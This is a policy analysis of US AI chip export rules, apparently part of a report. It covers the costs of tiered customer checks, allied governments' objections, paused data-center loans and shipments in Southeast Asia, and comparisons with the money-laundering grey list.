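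Cloud providers would be similarly tempted to refuse listed accounts. At the $118 an hour that the Commerce Department assumed in 2024, a ten-hour check costs $1,180, which may be more than a small account will ever bring in. If providers refused all 5,000 listed accounts and ran light checks on the rest, the checks would take only 95,000 hours. Providers would keep out 60 + (40 × 20%) = 68 prohibited customers, more than tiering catches. But they would also turn away 4,940 legitimate customers and give every prohibited customer in the listed group a strong reason to reroute. A regulator that judged providers only by how many prohibited customers they kept out would reward these refusals.

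### The numbers a regulator would need

Providers could easily supply the number and size of their foreign accounts, although matching accounts to ultimate parent companies would take work. Staff time records would show how long checks take. The Commerce Department assumed 20 minutes per account, far less than the ten hours used here for a full check, but its check was also less demanding.

Measuring catch rates requires undercover tests like those in *Global Shell Games*, using customers whose hidden owners are known to the researchers. Researchers should run the same test with genuine companies to measure false alarms, because a provider that flags almost everyone would also have a high catch rate.

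The number of prohibited customers is much harder to find, because undetected ones leave no record. Random full checks could provide an estimate, but at the invented rates a regulator would need to check nearly 30,000 unlisted accounts to expect to find ten prohibited customers. That would take about 297,000 hours, twice the budget for tiering. Sampling only the large unlisted accounts is more realistic and would take about 1,650 checks.

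The share of customers who reroute is probably the hardest number to obtain, because it depends on the rule itself and cannot be measured before a list takes effect. A regulator could watch for newly formed companies in unlisted countries that suddenly rent large clusters, then run full checks on a random sample of them. It would have to keep doing this, since customers may need a year or more to find good intermediaries.

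## Costs to relations with allies and partners

The calculations above exclude the harm a country list does to relations with the governments on it. Those governments may take offence at their rank. Investors may delay or cancel projects, and companies that trade in the same common market may face different rules. In the long run, customers may turn to suppliers outside the United States.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the evidence on it consists of official complaints, forecasts and inferences from its text. By early December, about two weeks after the Remote Access Rule took effect, lenders and chip suppliers had paused deals and deliveries, but any lasting loss of investment was still a prediction.

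### Europe's objections to the middle tier

On 13 January 2025, the day the White House announced the Diffusion Rule, the European commissioners for technology and trade, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that they were concerned about restrictions on selected EU member states and their companies. They wanted the EU to be able to buy advanced American chips without limits, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

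Poland, which was chairing meetings of EU ministers at the time, objected too. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the government would try to get the decision changed. Swiss officials also raised the issue with the US government, which had put Switzerland in the middle tier.

CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel bitterly slighted because they had strongly supported US security initiatives after Russia invaded Ukraine. It also thought forbidding a country to compete in AI would cause more resentment than telling it that it was unlikely to win.

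Offence is hard to measure. When BIS dropped the rule, it mentioned the "second-tier status" of dozens of countries, so the complaints had some effect, or at least provided a useful justification. But the new administration also had domestic reasons to abandon its predecessor's rule, and it might have done so even if no ally had complained.

None of the objecting governments won a place in the first tier, but the United States abandoned the tiers altogether. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with US requirements. The US government said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. This is close to what the tiers were supposed to achieve, but the two sides agreed to it while settling a tariff dispute, three months after BIS had stopped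 threatening to enforce the tiers.

### Ten member states inside, 17 outside

The first tier included ten EU members. The other 17 were in the middle tier: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. About 30% of the EU's people live in those 17 countries.

Companies in the EU's single market are supposed to compete on equal terms wherever they are based. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in Warsaw would have faced limits on its chip orders that a competitor in Berlin would not have. The 17 EU countries subject to these limits would each have had an allocation of 50,000 H100s, or about 850,000 in total. Malta, with fewer than 600,000 people, could not have passed its unused share to Poland, which has more than 36 million.

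The limits would also have complicated joint European projects. In December 2024 the EU chose seven sites for "AI factories", publicly funded computing centers for researchers and small companies. Two of them, in Greece and Luxembourg, would have been in the middle tier. EuroHPC, the joint body that buys European supercomputers, is also based in Luxembourg. Under a literal reading of the headquarters test, even a machine it owned in Germany might have fallen under the middle tier's limits, though BIS could have made an exception for a public body.

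The Remote Access Rule does not divide the EU in this way. None of the 27 members is a diversion-risk country, and the threshold for restricted customers is the same in Poland as in Germany.

### How the five listed governments responded

Singapore's government asked for access and offered cooperation. Within hours of the announcement, two ministries said they were talking to affected companies and US officials, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could help US authorities carry out checks in Singapore. In remarks compiled by HeadTopics, he said the government knows exactly how data centers there use their chips. He added that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them.

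Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, then discussed the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that they agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology. This agreement provides for further talks but does not grant an exemption.

Singapore has its own complaint about cooperation. Its investigators were already looking into Megaspeed when they learned, around June 2025, that BIS was also interested in the company. They asked the US authorities to help them get information from Supermicro, an American server maker, but Teo said Supermicro gave them very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. A government may especially resent being on a partner's list if it thinks it has done more than that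 partner.

In Malaysia, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data center operators to comply with the US requirements. He planned to inform all 117 approved projects once the US government had explained them, and wanted clarification on services to third parties. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and would need to see shipping documents before accusing anyone.

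Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinize data centers that import advanced chips and to act against any that re-export them. She also planned to talk with US officials to make sure chips kept arriving, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, described her country as "a friend of the US" and consistently nonaligned in The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026). Ten days later, she announced that the government would agree on a common position among its ministries, strengthen oversight and seek talks with the US authorities, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). She also urged data centers to find out who their customers are and what those customers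 use the computing power for, which is most of what BIS wants data centers to do.

Brazil's government was considering whether to challenge the restrictions or negotiate, but Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* found no significant concern within it. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining why Brazil was on the list and suggests the reason may be a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a data center. If so, listing the whole country seems unnecessary, because a project of that size for a Chinese company could easily exceed the worldwide threshold.

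China objected more strongly than any of the five countries. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, and its commerce ministry hinted at retaliation, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*. Capital Economics, a research firm quoted by The Straits Times, thinks China might tighten controls on exports of critical minerals, which would also hurt American allies that need them. But China would presumably have objected to any effective limit on its companies, with or without a list of partner countries.

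### Loans and shipments on hold

Bank loans provide the best early evidence of a financial cost. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* names three large loans in Malaysia and one in Thailand that ran into trouble within ten days of the announcement. The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* gives more detail on one of them.

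| Borrower | Loan | Data center and Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Malaysia, ByteDance | Some delayed their decision |
| Aolani | $480 million | Malaysia, ByteDance | Five discussed withdrawing or not joining |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia, Alibaba | One bank declined; others asked more questions |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand, Tencent | At least one fund declined |

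The four loans total about $7.75 billion. For comparison, data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to The Business Times' *'Data centre financing may hit the brakes'*. Most of the $7.75 billion is delayed rather than lost, and the borrowers may still find the money.

The delays also have causes other than the rule. A fall in AI shares had already made lenders nervous, and some recent loans included protection against tighter controls. GMI Cloud's lenders, for example, wanted to be able to demand full repayment if the US government put Tencent on a restricted list. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted by CNA, says some Malaysian deals were already on hold before the announcement.

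All four data centers serve Chinese customers, so lenders would have had reason to worry even if BIS had not listed Malaysia or Thailand. The Business Times reports that a lender to PaleBlueDot AI is also seeking legal advice. PaleBlueDot borrowed $255 million for chips in Japan that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu will use. The newspaper says Japan is not subject to the rule, but the limit on restricted customers applies there too. Much of the financial damage therefore probably comes from targeting Chinese customers, and BIS could not have avoided it by ranking its partners more favorably.

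The halt in shipments is better evidence of the harm done by listing a country. In late November, Dell and Supermicro told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia was not letting them deliver servers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The reports don't limit the halt to data centers with Chinese tenants, so it may affect a Thai hospital as well as a data center that rents to ByteDance. But they don't mention Brazil, which is also listed, so listing can't be the whole explanation. Nobody knew whether the halt was temporary. One cloud executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for the licence that existing services need within 90 days.

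How much investment the listed countries could lose is still guesswork, but recent figures show how much is at stake. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion at four ringgit to the dollar) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. In Indonesia, the category that consists largely of data centers attracted $10.7 billion in the same period, or 12.7% of all investment, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). Neither figure measures how much investment the rule has driven away.

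*US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (Thailand Business News, 2026) estimates that 32% to 63% of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has links to China. The Bank of Thailand at first expected only a limited impact, subject to conditions, according to *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (Thailand Business News, 2026). The bank's spokesperson, quoted by UDN, said the measure requires additional documents and is not a ban, but that the bank was still assessing the overall effect.

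Some of the cost could remain even if the US government reversed the rule. The rating agency S&P expects data center operators and lenders to stay more cautious in that case, because they have now seen how American policy can affect projects abroad.

### An advantage for American owners

Because of the exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, those companies and their local competitors face different rules in each listed country. Amazon can bring chips into its Singapore data centers without a licence if the seller reports the shipments, while a Singaporean competitor must apply for one and wait. The Straits Times calls this a "two-tier operating environment", and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that it will favor American cloud companies in Thailand.

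Hendrichs expects less disruption for companies that rent from American providers than for telecommunications companies, research institutes and governments that want their own chips. A Malaysian bank could still use advanced AI, but the Malaysian government would find it harder to build a national computing center. Officials who want control over their own infrastructure may not accept renting from Amazon as a substitute.

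Smugglers are probably less likely to use large American companies as cover, so the exemption has a security purpose. It also protects American market share, and foreign governments cannot easily tell which purpose mattered more. BIS could make the security argument more convincing by offering the same exemption to any operator that accepts inspections and reports its customers, wherever it is headquartered.

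The advantage may not last. On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers overseas. If he imposed it, Indonesia could have trouble getting chips for its own companies while American companies had less reason to build there.

Holland & Knight expect the Remote Access Rule to immediately disrupt any Israeli chip designer that is not already "approved". Most chip designers have no factories and pay foreign manufacturers to make their chips. The rule requires a licence before those manufacturers can transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight explain that designers headquartered in Israel cannot be authorized because Israel is not in an eligible country group.

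This requirement concerns manufacturing, not cloud customers, but it shows what happens when a regulator reuses an old list. The effect also depends on where a company has its headquarters. The chips that Nvidia's thousands of engineers in Israel work on count as American, but a start-up based in Israel may have to move its head office or wait for approval.

### What the money-laundering grey list cost

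The Financial Action Task Force's grey list is a parallel whose effects have been measured. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper covering emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that foreign capital inflows to grey-listed countries were lower by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product (GDP).

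A country with weak banks and corrupt officials attracts less investment whether or not it is listed, so Kida and Paetzold controlled for differences between countries. From a large set of economic and political characteristics, they used a machine-learning method to select the ones that best predicted capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing while holding those constant. They found declines of about 3.0% of GDP in direct investment, 2.9% in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% in other flows such as bank loans. These add up to more than 7.6% because they come from separate estimates.

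The method can adjust only for characteristics in the data. If investors were already leaving because of a scandal not recorded in the data, the estimate would wrongly attribute their departure to the list. An average is also a poor guide to the effect on any one country. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank payments and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change. Payments differ from capital flows, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

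The 7.6% estimate does not apply to chip controls, because a grey listing affects almost every cross-border payment, while the diversion-risk list affects one kind of equipment. For Indonesia, whose GDP is roughly $1.4 trillion, the estimate would imply a loss of about $106 billion, ten times what its data center category attracted in nine months. The comparison does show that a public label can cost a country money even when nobody bans business with it. Companies tend to react to the label itself, as Nvidia seems to have done when it stopped shipments instead of applying for licences one by one.

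### Turning to other suppliers

The shift to other suppliers that CSIS predicted has the weakest evidence of the four costs. Eduardo Araral, a public policy professor in Singapore quoted by CNA, says Southeast Asian countries should keep their options open and resist choosing between the United States and China. He and Liu Han-Wei, a law professor, also expect the new restrictions to encourage China to develop its own chips.

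In the short run, the Remote Access Rule may tie the listed countries more closely to American cloud companies, because renting from these companies is now the easiest way to use advanced chips there. Brazilian officials recognize that the United States largely controls the supply, which may be one reason for their mild response. A government would also find it hard to switch to Chinese chips, which are in short supply.

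The closest thing to an observed case of a country switching to Chinese chips comes from Malaysia. In May 2025, a deputy minister said the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by the end of 2026, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS had announced the week before that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the episode is weak evidence of how countries respond to tiers. Several years of purchasing data comparing listed countries with similar unlisted ones would be better evidence.

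### Listing as leverage

A list can also give a government a reason to cooperate, since the government's record affects licence decisions for local companies. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, and Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026) reports that the United States could also downgrade a country in its export-control system or restrict that country's access to other kinds of semiconductors.

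This strategy's first results look good, since all four Southeast Asian governments offered cooperation or urged compliance within two weeks. On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and others on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). He also said only trusted partners would keep their access. Maria Monica Wihardja, the researcher quoted earlier on the region's export laws, calls the listing "a good wake-up call" that could make Southeast Asia more attractive to investors in the long run.

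Some of this cooperation was already under way. Singapore was investigating Megaspeed and had helped US officials inspect it. Malaysia's trade minister had apparently said the week before the announcement that data centers would have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Fear of being listed may have prompted these steps, but the listing itself can't have caused them. Indonesia's response is newer, but so far it has only appealed to data centers.

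An Indonesian export-control law, full enforcement of Thailand's existing law, or a record of completed inspections would be stronger evidence. BIS could encourage all three by publishing what a country must do to leave the list. Without published conditions, Singapore has little reason to believe that more inspections will change its status.

BIS can also put pressure on companies without ranking countries. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. Listing requires evidence against each company and misses companies that nobody has noticed, but it doesn't delay a university's order because of what others in its country did.

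### Uniform checking also burdens allies

Checking all customers the same way avoids ranking allies, but it treats them the same as adversaries. The 2024 proposed rule offered governments no reward for improving their export controls, because customers from their countries would have faced the same questions either way.

Privacy law would also cause friction. A uniform check collects personal data from people in allied countries and keeps it where US officials can demand it. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of US government access to such data. No court has tested the Commerce Department's view that European law allowed its proposed checks, because the rule never took effect.

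Targeting customers by country reduces this problem but does not remove it. A data center in Frankfurt may have to give a Taiwanese server maker the names of its customers' owners, many of them private individuals in Europe, to show that the customers are not Chinese-owned. A uniform rule could reduce the friction by accepting checks that providers already do under an ally's law. US officials would then have to decide which countries' laws were good enough, and the countries they left out would have the same complaint that Poland had.
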